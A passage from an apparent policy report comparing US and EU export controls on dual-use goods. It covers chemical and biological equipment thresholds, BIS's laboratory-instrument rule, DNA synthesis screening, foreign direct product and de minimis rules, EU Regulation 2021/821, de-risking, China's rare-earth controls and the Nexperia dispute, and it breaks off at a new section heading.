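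The American version of the list, published by eCFR, controls chemical reactors by volume and material, whether or not they were built to make poison gas. A reactor needs a licence for many destinations if it holds between 100 and 20,000 litres and the surfaces that touch the chemicals are made of glass, titanium, nickel-rich alloys or similar materials. The list now covers catalogue reactors of the kind that escaped West German control in 1984, if they are big enough. Smaller laboratory glassware can still be controlled only through the catch-all.

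The entry for fermenters covers vessels of 20 litres or more that can grow microorganisms without releasing aerosols. These criteria don't distinguish a weapons programme from a vaccine maker, since both want large vessels that protect their staff. A smaller vessel can grow the same organism in smaller amounts, but a lower limit would affect many more universities and food companies. Designs also change, so the entry now has a note clarifying that it includes disposable bioreactors.

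Machine tools come under other regimes. A tool that cuts car parts can also cut parts for missiles or uranium centrifuges, so the lists define controlled tools by measures such as positioning accuracy and the number of axes that can move at once. But software can correct a machine's errors, and a new controller can coordinate more axes. One American entry therefore measures accuracy "with all compensations available", and others cover control software and circuit boards for upgrades. Even so, the owner may improve a machine after a licensing officer has assessed it for export.

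The control on peptide synthesisers is an example of how officials set a technical threshold. These machines build short chains of amino acids, which include many medicines and some toxins. The National Law Review reported that BIS first proposed thresholds for chain length, yield and purity. One commenter pointed out that a control on automated machines would miss most large-scale peptide production, which is manual. Companies also feared that the rule would weaken American technology without doing much to limit biological weapons, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adopts New Chem/Bio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule* (2024). The final entry drops length and purity, and covers automated machines that can make at least one millimole (a measure of quantity) of peptide.

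In 2024, Australia Group members agreed to control peptide synthesisers. BIS put the decision into force that December with its *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024). The European Commission added the machines to the EU's common list with its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), published on 14 November 2025. For almost eleven months, American exporters therefore faced a control that was not yet on the EU's common list, although both sides had already agreed to it.

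### The American rule on instruments that produce data

In January 2025 BIS imposed controls beyond those of the Australia Group. *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) covers two kinds of instrument that cannot make a weapon themselves. The first is flow cytometers, which measure several characteristics of individual cells at once, if they have at least 26 detectors or are designed for spectral analysis. The second is certain mass spectrometers that analyse whole proteins. Medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration are exempt.

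BIS worried that "countries of concern" could use the large, high-quality biological datasets these instruments generate to train AI systems for military purposes. The uses it named were human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, new synthetic materials and "possibly biological weapons". The path from these instruments to a weapon is much less direct than for a fermenter, in which someone can grow the pathogen itself. A military could also obtain such data from other sources, and BIS cites no case in the rule of a weapon developed this way.

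BIS controls fermenters to limit the spread of chemical and biological weapons, but it controls these instruments for national security and regional stability. It applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for exports to China. Exports to many other destinations qualify for an exception and need no individual licence.

The rule took effect immediately as an interim measure, and BIS accepted comments until March 2025. WilmerHale's *Hic Sunt Dracones* (2025) found that most of the Biden administration's last-minute export rules appeared to be unaffected by President Trump's freeze on new regulations. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, reports no later change to the rule, and the entry was still on the American list in August 2026.

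### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that sell synthetic DNA make it to match a sequence the customer sends. Those that screen orders compare each sequence with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. Unlike export controls, screening can also apply to domestic orders.

In the United States, the screening requirement has depended on research funding. A 2024 White House framework required institutions with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and his AI plan that July again tied screening to federal funding. Such a rule does not cover privately funded buyers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that, if adopted, would legally require suppliers on the EU market to screen, regardless of who is paying.

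A benchtop synthesiser weakens this safeguard because users can make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. Export controls cover only the more capable machines. The US control list entry covers automated devices designed to make continuous strands longer than 1,500 DNA letters with an error rate below 5% in a single run. Since 2021, BIS has also controlled software for these machines that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences.

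### One synthesiser, two legal systems

Suppose a company in Ghent, in Flanders, sells a benchtop DNA synthesiser for €100,000 to a university in a country outside the Australia Group. American parts account for €30,000 of the price.

| Question | Flemish authority | BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have power over the sale? | Yes, because the machine leaves the EU from Flanders | Only if the American content is high enough or another rule on foreign-made goods applies |
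| Is the machine listed? | Yes, if it meets the Australia Group threshold | Yes, on the same threshold |
| What if it is not listed? | The company needs a licence if it has grounds to suspect a weapons use | BIS can apply its own catch-all, but only if it has power over the sale |

Whether the sale also needs BIS's permission depends on the type of American parts as well as their €30,000 value. The 25% threshold from the ASML case applies to most destinations, but it counts only parts that would themselves need an American licence for that country. If the parts are ordinary pumps and valves, the controlled share is zero and the Flemish authority decides alone. If they are controlled electronics, the share is 30% and the company needs permission from both governments, so BIS could refuse a sale that Flanders had approved.

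If the machine makes strands of only 500 letters, neither list covers it. But if the Ghent company learns that the university's laboratory has an unexplained link to an army research institute, and begins to suspect work on biological weapons, it needs a Flemish licence. In a member state without a suspicion rule, the same company would need a licence only if the authorities told it so, although it would have to notify them if it knew of such a use. BIS would have no power over the sale if the American parts were uncontrolled, unless one of its rules on goods made with American technology applied.

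Those rules can cover goods made in Europe. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that two German subsidiaries had made using American technology. According to Miller & Chevalier, Bosch needed American licences because it knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users. The university would face a comparable rule only if BIS had singled it out as it did Huawei.

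### Whether the partners agree more easily here than on chips

The United States and the European Union may have calmer relations over this equipment and these materials than over chips because they agree on the harm and their exporters lose little. Some evidence supports this explanation. Both partners use the Australia Group's lists, and according to a Federal Register notice, BIS trusts the group's other members enough that it has dropped its chemical and biological controls on specified pathogens and toxins sent to them.

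The sums are also small. BIS expected the laboratory-instrument rule to add about 1,170 licences a year, roughly 4% of the applications it handled in 2025. Cytek Biosciences (2026), an American company that makes flow cytometers, reported total revenue of $201.5 million for 2025, about a fiftieth of ASML's sales to China alone.

The 1980s cases suggest that the explanation is at best incomplete. West Germany repeatedly condemned Iraq's use of chemical weapons, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned. Little money was at stake, since four of Pilot Plant's facilities cost Iraq a total of 7.5 million marks, according to The Jewish Press (2015), citing Der Spiegel. These conditions should have made cooperation easy, but the two governments argued over what the equipment could do, German law gave officials few grounds to stop it, and Washington had its own reasons not to push hard over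 Iraq. Public embarrassment over Rabta did more to change German policy than years of private warnings.

Catch-all controls have since removed one of those obstacles, but the argument over facts could easily return. An intelligence agency may be unwilling to share its evidence that a university is a front, and without that evidence a European licensing office may be unwilling to block a sale and defend the decision in court.

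The 2025 instrument rule suggests that the reason for a control matters more than the value of the trade. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a software company's summary of the EU list that took effect on 20 November 2026, mentions no new entry for flow cytometers or mass spectrometers. A European manufacturer can generally sell a 30-detector cytometer to a Chinese university unless a catch-all or a national control applies, while BIS would apply a presumption of denial to an American competitor's licence application. The trade is tiny compared with ASML's, but the American case for restricting it rests mainly on China's military development, as it does for chips.

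## Who has legal power over an export in the United States and in the European Union

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of flow cytometers in January 2025 with a rule that took effect immediately. In the EU, one authority lists an item, others license its export, and national prosecutors and courts deal with breaches, so no single office could have imposed such a rule for all member states.

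### The American system: one statute and one rulebook

BIS makes its rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For long periods before the Act, an older export law had expired, and presidents kept export controls in force by declaring national emergencies. The 2018 Act gave the controls a permanent basis and a new focus on emerging technologies, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Congress also exempted BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments, so BIS can enforce a control on the day of publication.

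An exporter first has to work out whether an item is "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, which contain the detailed rules. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* includes everything located in the United States, American-made items anywhere in the world, and some items made abroad. If a Munich laboratory bought an American spectrometer ten years ago and now wants to sell it to Brazil, US rules apply to the sale. Whether the laboratory needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the buyer. The regulations don't cover published information or the results of fundamental research.

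The 25% threshold from the ASML and Ghent cases belongs to a minimum-content rule, known as the *de minimis* rule. The threshold for controlled American content depends on the destination and the product:

- For most destinations, including China, US rules apply if the share is above 25%.
- For a few embargoed countries, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba, they apply if it is above 10%.
- For certain products there is no minimum. Examples are some high-performance computers with American chips and some chipmaking machines bound for China.

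A German machine worth €1 million might contain €200,000 of American electronics that would need a licence for both China and Iran. With a 20% American share, the content rule gives BIS power over a sale of the machine to Iran but not over a sale to China.

One of the zero thresholds, which covers a class of equipment for making advanced chips, has an unusual exception. BIS waives the threshold if the country that first exported the machine has put the same equipment on its own control list. An ally can therefore regain control over such sales by adopting the American restriction itself, as long as the American content stays below the ordinary threshold.

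The foreign direct product rule applies even to goods with no American parts, because it depends on how the goods are made. The regulations define a direct product as "the immediate product" of using a technology or software, according to Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology*. A chip made in Taiwan with American equipment can qualify.

The rule has several versions, and BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* sorts them by the American technology or equipment used, the resulting product, and the product's destination or user. A sale has to match on all three. One version covers a group of Chinese computing companies and institutes marked with a special footnote on the Entity List. It applies to any item made with certain American electronics, computing or telecommunications technology if the exporter knows that one of these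 organisations is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into something it makes, buys or orders. A similar version covers Huawei, the customer in the Bosch case.

In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to more foreign chipmaking equipment, in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). On CSIS's reading, the new version treats a chip as American if American machines helped to make it, which is true of practically every chip. Almost every modern chipmaking machine contains such a chip. BIS exempted exports from some allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but it can withdraw the exemption.

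### American controls on companies and people

A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. It adds a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the federal rules. Any one department can therefore keep a foreign company on the list even if the others vote to remove it.

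The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act still faster by sending an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that a named transaction or type of sale now needs a licence. The requirement begins when the company receives the letter. Under BIS's rules on end uses and end users, the company may not proceed without a licence even if the goods are already on their way. The US government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in this way. Competitors and allied governments may learn of such a letter only if someone makes it public.

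An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer on its staff, American law treats this as a "deemed export" to China, and the company needs the same licence it would need to send the technology to Shanghai. Engineers with permanent residence in the United States are exempt. The order of June 2026 raised the harder question of whether a foreigner who uses an AI model over the internet also receives an export.

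BIS also controls what Americans do abroad. In October 2022 it announced that American citizens and companies needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if they handled only foreign technology. It had previously used this power for activities connected with weapons of mass destruction. CSIS calls the change novel because BIS justified it by saying that supporting advanced chip production could itself involve supporting such weapons.

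Companies have little chance of overturning these decisions in court. The 2018 Act excludes the judicial review that applies to most federal agencies. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued after BIS put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that ordinary review was unavailable, so the company could argue only that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers under the statute or had violated the Constitution. The court refused to suspend the listing.

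A person who wilfully breaks American export rules risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can impose a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also bar a company from receiving American goods and technology. For a foreign manufacturer that depends on American components and software, such a ban is often the strongest threat, because BIS can impose it without a foreign court's help.

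This speed applies to new restrictions, while licences are slower because the other departments can object. Some members of Congress want those departments to have more say over the rules as well. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a 2026 CSIS commentary, describes a bill that would let State, Defense or Energy propose controls directly, so that Commerce could no longer delay them.

### The European system: a common list and national decisions

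EU export controls are based on Regulation 2021/821, which applies directly in all 27 member states. Its Annex I is the common control list, with more than 1,800 items in ten categories, according to the European Commission's *The implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026).

Article 4 contains the catch-all and limits it to items that may serve one of these uses:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them;
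- a military use in a country under an arms embargo;
- as parts for military goods that somebody exported from the EU without permission.

A national authority's notice under Article 4 binds one exporter, as an is-informed letter does, but the authority can issue it only on narrower grounds. It cannot do so simply because a sale would help China's chip industry.

Fifteen member states have a suspicion rule like the one in Flanders and Wallonia, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026). The eleven without one include Germany, France and the Netherlands, where many of the EU's most advanced manufacturers are based.

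Article 5, the rule on unlisted spyware, covers repression and serious violations of human rights and the laws of war. It requires exporters to examine the buyer and report what they find. The European Commission reported that in 2024 member states received 320 applications for surveillance products, listed or not, issued 293 authorisations and refused 13. Most of the applications concerned systems for intercepting telecommunications.

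Under Article 9, a member state may ban exports of an unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. Nineteen countries report measures under this article, though some describe only a legal power and no list of goods. The lists published in the Official Journal of the European Union differ greatly. Germany controls quantum computers from 34 qubits (the basic units of such a machine), subject to limits on their error rate. It also controls fermenters of 10 litres or more for Iran and North Korea, half the size at which the common list starts. Italy requires licences for small aircraft engines going to Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan. Lithuania prohibits companies from taking many goods, from ball bearings to smartphones, across its road borders with non-EU countries.

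An export control in one member state does not bind the others. Article 10 allows another government to require a licence based on the first state's published list, but it must inform the exporter that the item may be intended for a use that threatens public security. Most dual-use goods move freely within the EU, and according to the law firm Kneppelhout, the Dutch order on chipmaking equipment generally does not cover transfers to other member states. A trader might therefore try to send a measuring instrument from Eindhoven to Antwerp and export it from there. Article 11 lets a government require a licence for the transfer to Antwerp if the trader knows that the goods will leave the EU, and the Netherlands can do this in individual cases.

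EU law has much less effect outside the EU than American law has outside the United States. If a Boston laboratory buys a German spectrometer and later sells it to Brazil, it does not normally need a new EU licence, although the original German licence may restrict resale. The EU also has no deemed-export rule, so showing a controlled file to a Chinese engineer in Eindhoven is not an export. The closest provision is Article 8, on technical assistance. It can apply to help given to a foreign resident visiting the EU, but only in connection with the weapons and military uses in Article 4.

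The EU has no general equivalent of the US Entity List. According to CSIS, member states have to use sanctions to restrict a named buyer. EU sanctions generally require all 27 governments to agree. The EU has listed many companies this way since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, including companies outside Russia. The United States, by contrast, needs only a majority vote of one committee to add a Chinese chipmaker to the Entity List.

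### Why the Union makes the list and member states grant the licences

The EU treaties give the Union exclusive power over trade policy. There are no routine customs checks between member states, so if each had its own export rules, companies could ship through the most permissive state. But under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a government protect its essential security interests in the arms trade and withhold information whose disclosure would harm them. Control over arms exports has therefore stayed largely national. Dual-use exports involve both trade and security, and governments have disputed which part of the treaties should prevail.

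In October 1995, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a state could treat the export controls at issue in two German cases as security policy, outside the common trade policy. In *Werner*, German officials had refused to let a company export an industrial furnace to Libya. In *Leifer*, a court in Darmstadt, where the Samarra prosecutions took place, was trying men accused of supplying plant and chemicals to Iraq without licences.

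The Court held that the controls were trade policy even when their purpose was security, because otherwise a government could escape the common rules simply by citing security. But the rules of the time allowed national restrictions on grounds of public security, and the Court read that phrase broadly. A serious disturbance to foreign relations or to the peaceful coexistence of nations could threaten a state's security, so Germany could restrict the exports if the restriction was proportionate.

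Under later judgments of the EU Court of Justice, governments still have wide discretion over individual exports, but they must exercise it within EU law. In 2008 the Court refused to let Italy use the arms exception to buy helicopters without a public tender, because the helicopters were certain to have civilian uses but only might have military ones. In 2020, in a case about phone and internet records, it held that EU law does not stop applying just because a measure is meant to protect national security.

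The practical reason for leaving licences with the member states is that decisions can depend on secret intelligence. An authority that suspects a front company may be relying on a secret source, and Article 346 protects its government from having to share the information with Brussels. To limit contradictory decisions, the regulation requires an authority to check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical sale and, if so, to consult that state before deciding. The authority may still approve the sale but must explain why. Member states also enforce the rules, and they reported 270 infringements and 144 penalties in 2024, up from 192 and 122 the year before, according to the European Commission.

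### Whether the Netherlands can control items outside Wassenaar

Two CSIS publications differ on whether a government can, on its own, control exports of items that the Wassenaar Arrangement does not already cover. The 2026 commentary states that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot. The earlier study finds that American allies generally can, and cites Article 9 for EU member states.

Article 9 covers items that are not on the common list (Annex I), and the Netherlands has used it to control such items. Its June 2023 order introduced a licence requirement for advanced chipmaking equipment not listed in Annex I, according to the order's title as translated by the law firm Mayer Brown (2023). In April 2025 the government widened the order to certain measuring and inspection equipment, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing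 equipment to be tightened* (2025). The Netherlands also requires licences to export 37 chemicals to Iraq, whoever the buyer is. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its own controls in 2023 under a law from 1949.

The commentary also argues that joining an American-led control on DUV machines would require slow and difficult legislation. A permanent treaty or a Dutch copy of the foreign direct product rule might require that, but a minister can add another item to the Dutch list by order. The commentary itself describes Dutch restrictions on sales to advanced Chinese factories, which suggests that the government has the power to impose them.

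The Dutch minister must, however, justify the order on grounds of public security or human rights, so protecting ASML from a future Chinese competitor would not be a lawful reason. The exporter can challenge the order in a Dutch court as disproportionate. The order also covers only exports from the Netherlands, not goods made in Malaysia from a Dutch design. When a Dutch government declines to match an American control on exports from Dutch territory, it is usually making a political choice, and American negotiators are entitled to treat it that way.

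### How the EU extended its list despite Russia

Countries adopted more national controls partly because the Wassenaar Arrangement had stopped producing new multilateral ones. A new entry can take up to three years even in good conditions, according to CSIS, and Russia can block any proposal. In January 2024 the European Commission suggested adding the blocked items to the EU's common control list anyway.

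The Commission can amend Annex I by a delegated act, a measure that becomes law unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The regulation limits this power by tying the list to commitments made in the multilateral regimes. Most Wassenaar members had agreed among themselves to control the items that Russia had blocked. The Commission relied on commitments that member states had made "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement" (European Commission, *The delegation of power to adopt delegated acts conferred on the Commission*, 2026). On this view, states could make a binding commitment as members of the regime even though the regime as a whole had not adopted the controls.

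The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 November. It added quantum computers, some of their components, and equipment for making and testing advanced chips. Finland reported that the new common list had replaced nearly all of its national one. The European Parliament's *Role of trade in strengthening the EU's economic security* (2026), a resolution adopted in June, welcomed the update and acknowledged that Russia had vetoed the Wassenaar version.

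The legal argument is workable, but an exporter could object that a regime that decides by consensus creates no commitments when one member refuses. The method also depends on the member states, because the Commission can only turn what they have already agreed into a common rule. If the Netherlands wants a control and most other governments do not, it still has to use Article 9.

The Commission has therefore also tried to coordinate the national lists. In April 2025 it recommended that governments tell it and one another about planned controls before adopting them, and share information on how they use Articles 9 and 10. Other governments can then decide whether to adopt the same control. The recommendation is not binding, and a government that considers a matter urgent or secret can go ahead alone.

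A larger change could come from the Commission's evaluation of the whole regulation. The Commission promised the evaluation in *Strengthening EU economic security* (December 2025) and said it would examine how the growing use of national controls affects the single market. It launched the evaluation in June 2026. A consultation for specialists ran until 11 September and a public one until 15 October, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation* and MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026).

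The European Parliament has called the present system a "patchwork". In a resolution, it asked for an urgent revision with uniform controls and a new Commission unit with power to enforce them. The resolution has no legal force. For these changes to become law, the Commission would have to propose a new regulation, and the governments in the Council would have to accept a loss of their own power.

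### The two systems side by side

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations | Regulation 2021/821, with national laws and lists |
| Who adds a control | BIS, by a rule or a letter to one company | The Commission for the common list; each member state for its own list |
| Who decides on a licence | BIS, with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State | The authority of the member state concerned |
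| Reach abroad | American goods anywhere, foreign goods with enough American content, and some foreign goods made with American technology | Mainly exports and services from the EU; little control over later resale |
| Control of persons | Entity List, deemed exports, and limits on what Americans may do abroad | Sanctions on named buyers, and limits on technical assistance |
| Court review | Very narrow | National courts, which can refer questions to the Court of Justice |
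| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison, large fines, and loss of access to American goods | Set by each member state; EU law requires them to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive |

### What this means for negotiations

Suppose the United States wants the EU to stop sales of a particular etching tool to China. The Commission can discuss the risk on behalf of all 27 member states and, if they agree, add the tool to the common list. Exporters in every member state would then need a licence, but the listing would not itself block sales. Only national authorities can refuse a licence, and the Commission cannot guarantee that they all will. BIS can publish a presumption of denial for the applications it receives, whereas a European equivalent would require 27 governments to adopt the same licensing policy and keep to it.

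American officials who want to stop a specific machine therefore have good reason to go straight to the government that licenses it, as they did with ASML in 2018. They get an answer sooner, but that government then faces Chinese retaliation largely alone. According to the 2026 CSIS commentary, American pressure on one member state could also undercut the EU's effort to build a common policy. A smaller country would be safer if the Commission took the lead, but the country would first have to give the Commission more say over decisions that national officials now make.

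BIS's speed also creates problems for its partners. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would withdraw it. A European government that had changed its own law to match would have been left with a control that the US government no longer wanted. The EU's common list takes longer to change, but no single minister can remove an item from it.

According to the same CSIS commentary, BIS has restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back working contacts with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements. Those contacts matter most for technical thresholds, where a small difference in wording decides which machines need a licence. Without them, BIS can still write American rules quickly, but it will have more trouble agreeing with European governments on matching controls.

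## De-risking and how it differs from denying technology to a rival

Since 2023, officials in Washington and Europe have both used "de-risking" to describe their policies towards China, but those policies have different aims. The different aims make it harder for them to agree on technical thresholds for their controls.

### How the term entered official use

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, brought the term "de-risking" into EU policy on 30 March 2023 with her *Speech by President von der Leyen on EU-China relations* (2023). She argued that decoupling from China was neither viable nor in Europe's interest, and that the EU should "de-risk" instead. China took 9% of the EU's goods exports and supplied more than 20% of its goods imports, and she considered most of this trade harmless. She was concerned about the EU's reliance on China for 98% of its rare earths,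 a group of metals used in strong magnets, and about China's retaliation against Lithuania after Taiwan opened an office in Vilnius. She also worried that European money and know-how could strengthen the Chinese army.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, adopted her term four weeks later in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023). He promised that American export controls would cover only technology that could tilt the military balance. In May the G7 group of large, rich democracies met in Hiroshima and pledged to de-risk without decoupling. That wording reflected European and Japanese worries about pushing Beijing too hard, according to Arab News' *G7 pledge to "de-risk" from China reflects concerns from Europe and Japan* (2023). At the end of June the EU's national leaders agreed to "de-risk and diversify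 where necessary and appropriate", as JD Supra's *Unveiling the New European Economic Security Strategy* records.

De-risking means reducing specific dangerous links while leaving other trade open. Governments try to keep sensitive technology from reaching hostile armed forces and to depend less on a few foreign suppliers. The G7 (2023) included both aims in one statement.

Decoupling would separate the two economies much more broadly, and some Americans want that. Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, replied to Sullivan in a Brookings collection, calling de-risking insufficient and decoupling essential. He objected that the Biden administration still trusted market forces to produce a good economic relationship with China.

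A government that practises technology denial wants to hold a rival back in a whole field, such as advanced chips. Sullivan described such an aim in September 2022, when he said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies.

| Policy | Chinese magnets for car motors | A chipmaking machine for a civilian factory in China | Chinese washing machines |
|---|---|---|---|
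| De-risking | Find other suppliers and build up stocks | Refuse it if the technology is likely to help the army | Keep buying |
| Technology denial | No direct concern | Refuse it if it would help China's chip industry catch up | Keep buying |
| Decoupling | Stop buying | Refuse it | Stop buying |

Most of the friction between the partners concerns the middle column. A factory that makes phone chips today may make chips for missiles or military AI tomorrow, so an official who only wants to prevent leaks can reach the same decision as one who wants to hold China back. Sullivan's test of the military balance does not resolve this, because people disagree about how much general computing power adds to military strength. Denial can also make the other half of de-risking harder, since a country that loses access to chipmaking machines may retaliate by withholding magnets.

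### The EU's lists of risks

The Commission turned von der Leyen's speech into policy that June with the *European Economic Security Strategy* (2023), which sorts the risks into four categories:

- **Supply chains:** shortages or price surges in energy, medicines and other critical goods.
- **Infrastructure:** sabotage or disruption of pipelines, undersea cables, power plants and networks.
- **Technology leakage:** espionage, or the loss of know-how that could strengthen foreign armed forces and intelligence services.
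- **Economic coercion:** foreign governments using trade or investment to force a change of policy.

The Commission promised that its measures would be proportionate to the risk and precise about the goods they covered. It took a harder line in December 2025, when it announced in *Strengthening EU economic security* that it would use its trade, competition, cybersecurity and funding powers more assertively, and that governments and industry would sometimes have to accept economic costs. It chose six areas for early action: supply chains, inbound investment, defence and space, critical technologies, sensitive data, and infrastructure.

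The European Commission also listed signs of a high-risk dependency. One is that a single foreign country or operator controls at least 60% of the EU's supply. Others are that many sectors need the input, that defence or a critical technology relies on it, that the supplying country has already used dependence as a weapon or threatened to, and that state support is creating overcapacity. A product need not show all of these signs. Rare earths show at least four. To reduce such dependencies, the Commission is exploring ways to encourage companies in high-risk sectors to buy from at least two suppliers. It has also mobilised €3 billion for investment in critical minerals, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

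These lists are broad. The Commission's examples range from drone parts and solar inverters to animal feed additives. The European Parliament has pointed out that EU law does not define economic security, and has asked for an action plan and concrete targets. Without them, an industry that merely dislikes Chinese competition can present that competition as a security problem, which makes de-risking less precise than promised.

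The EU is also better equipped to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers than to stop technology leaks. The Commission can impose anti-dumping duties, negotiate trade agreements and fund a European refinery, but it depends largely on national authorities to prevent leaks.

### Investment in both directions

A foreign company that cannot buy a machine may try to acquire the company that makes it. EU countries and the Commission have therefore exchanged information about foreign takeovers since October 2020, and by June 2023 they had reviewed more than 1,000 transactions. They can raise concerns about a deal in another member state, but that state's government makes the final decision. In January 2024 the Commission proposed a stricter regulation that would require every member state to screen investments. The Parliament's resolution of June 2026 still listed it as a proposal.

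Investment can also transfer technology abroad. A European fund that backs a chip start-up in Shanghai may give it money, contacts and management experience without exporting any controlled items. In 2023 von der Leyen suggested a new instrument for such cases, limited to a few technologies with military uses. The Commission took a much weaker step in January 2025, when it recommended that member states review outbound investments in chips, AI and quantum technology, including deals made since 2021, but did not require them to stop any.

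Since 2 January 2025, binding US Treasury rules have prohibited some American investments in Chinese companies in the same three fields and required investors to report others. One prohibition covers investment in developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. In December 2025 Congress gave the programme a statutory basis.

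An American venture fund would therefore have to abandon a deal with a Shanghai developer whose model exceeded the threshold, but a Dutch fund could take its place unless Dutch law prevented it. US officials complain about the same kind of backfilling in equipment sales, although China can replace cheap capital much more easily than an ASML machine.

### China's rare-earth controls

In April 2025, shortly after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and magnets containing them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for high-performance magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China's dispute was with the United States, but the rule applied to exports to every country. By June several European makers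 of car parts had stopped production lines because they could not get magnets.

China went further on 9 October. It added five more rare earths, along with processing equipment and battery materials, to its export controls, and claimed authority over foreign-made products that contained Chinese rare earths. The threshold was 0.1% of the product's value, compared with the usual 25% under the American rule for foreign products with US content. A German company could have needed Beijing's permission to sell a German-made motor to a customer in Texas.

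After President Xi Jinping met Trump at a summit in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause, but only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The pause never covered the licence requirement of April 2025, which remains in force.

De-risking did poorly in this test. Von der Leyen had named the danger two years earlier, citing the figure of 98%, and European factories still ran out of magnets within weeks. New mines and refineries take many years to build, so the shortage does not prove that the strategy cannot work, but companies and governments could have stockpiled magnets much faster. The EU also had little influence over how the October crisis ended, because Trump and Xi negotiated the pause between themselves.

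### The Nexperia affair

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that go into almost every car. The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025, BIS's affiliates rule extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, including Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a law from 1952 to give himself a veto over major decisions at Nexperia. He cited serious problems in its management and a danger that production and know-how would leave Europe. In early October a court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder, as Nexperia's chief executive and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under outside management. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to go for Nexperia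 to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied that it had acted under American pressure.

China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, where workers package and test chips made largely from European wafers, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers had few spare chips. At the end of October, Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, while European carmakers warned they might have to stop too. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

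Nexperia remains divided. In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to interfere with the court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia. Those officials plan to look for investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech could face penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no force in China, according to the state-run Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The Chinese operations have meanwhile rebuilt much of their own supply chain. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thinks the two halves could reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

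Karremans wanted to keep a supplier and its knowledge in Europe, but the immediate result was that the supply stopped. His government had looked at who owned the company and where the know-how was, but China could block the packaging step. A better map of the supply chain might have led him to secure other packaging capacity first. The extent to which Washington caused the affair is harder to judge. The timing suggests a connection, but the Dutch also had their own complaints about Zhang, and a court had to accept the case for suspending him.

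The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the affiliates rule on 10 November 2025, after about six weeks, as part of the truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the suspension's expiry to 10 January 2027, the same date as for China's rare-earth measures. The Dutch still had a divided company and a lawsuit over their intervention, which had coincided with the rule.

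### When the leading partner changes course

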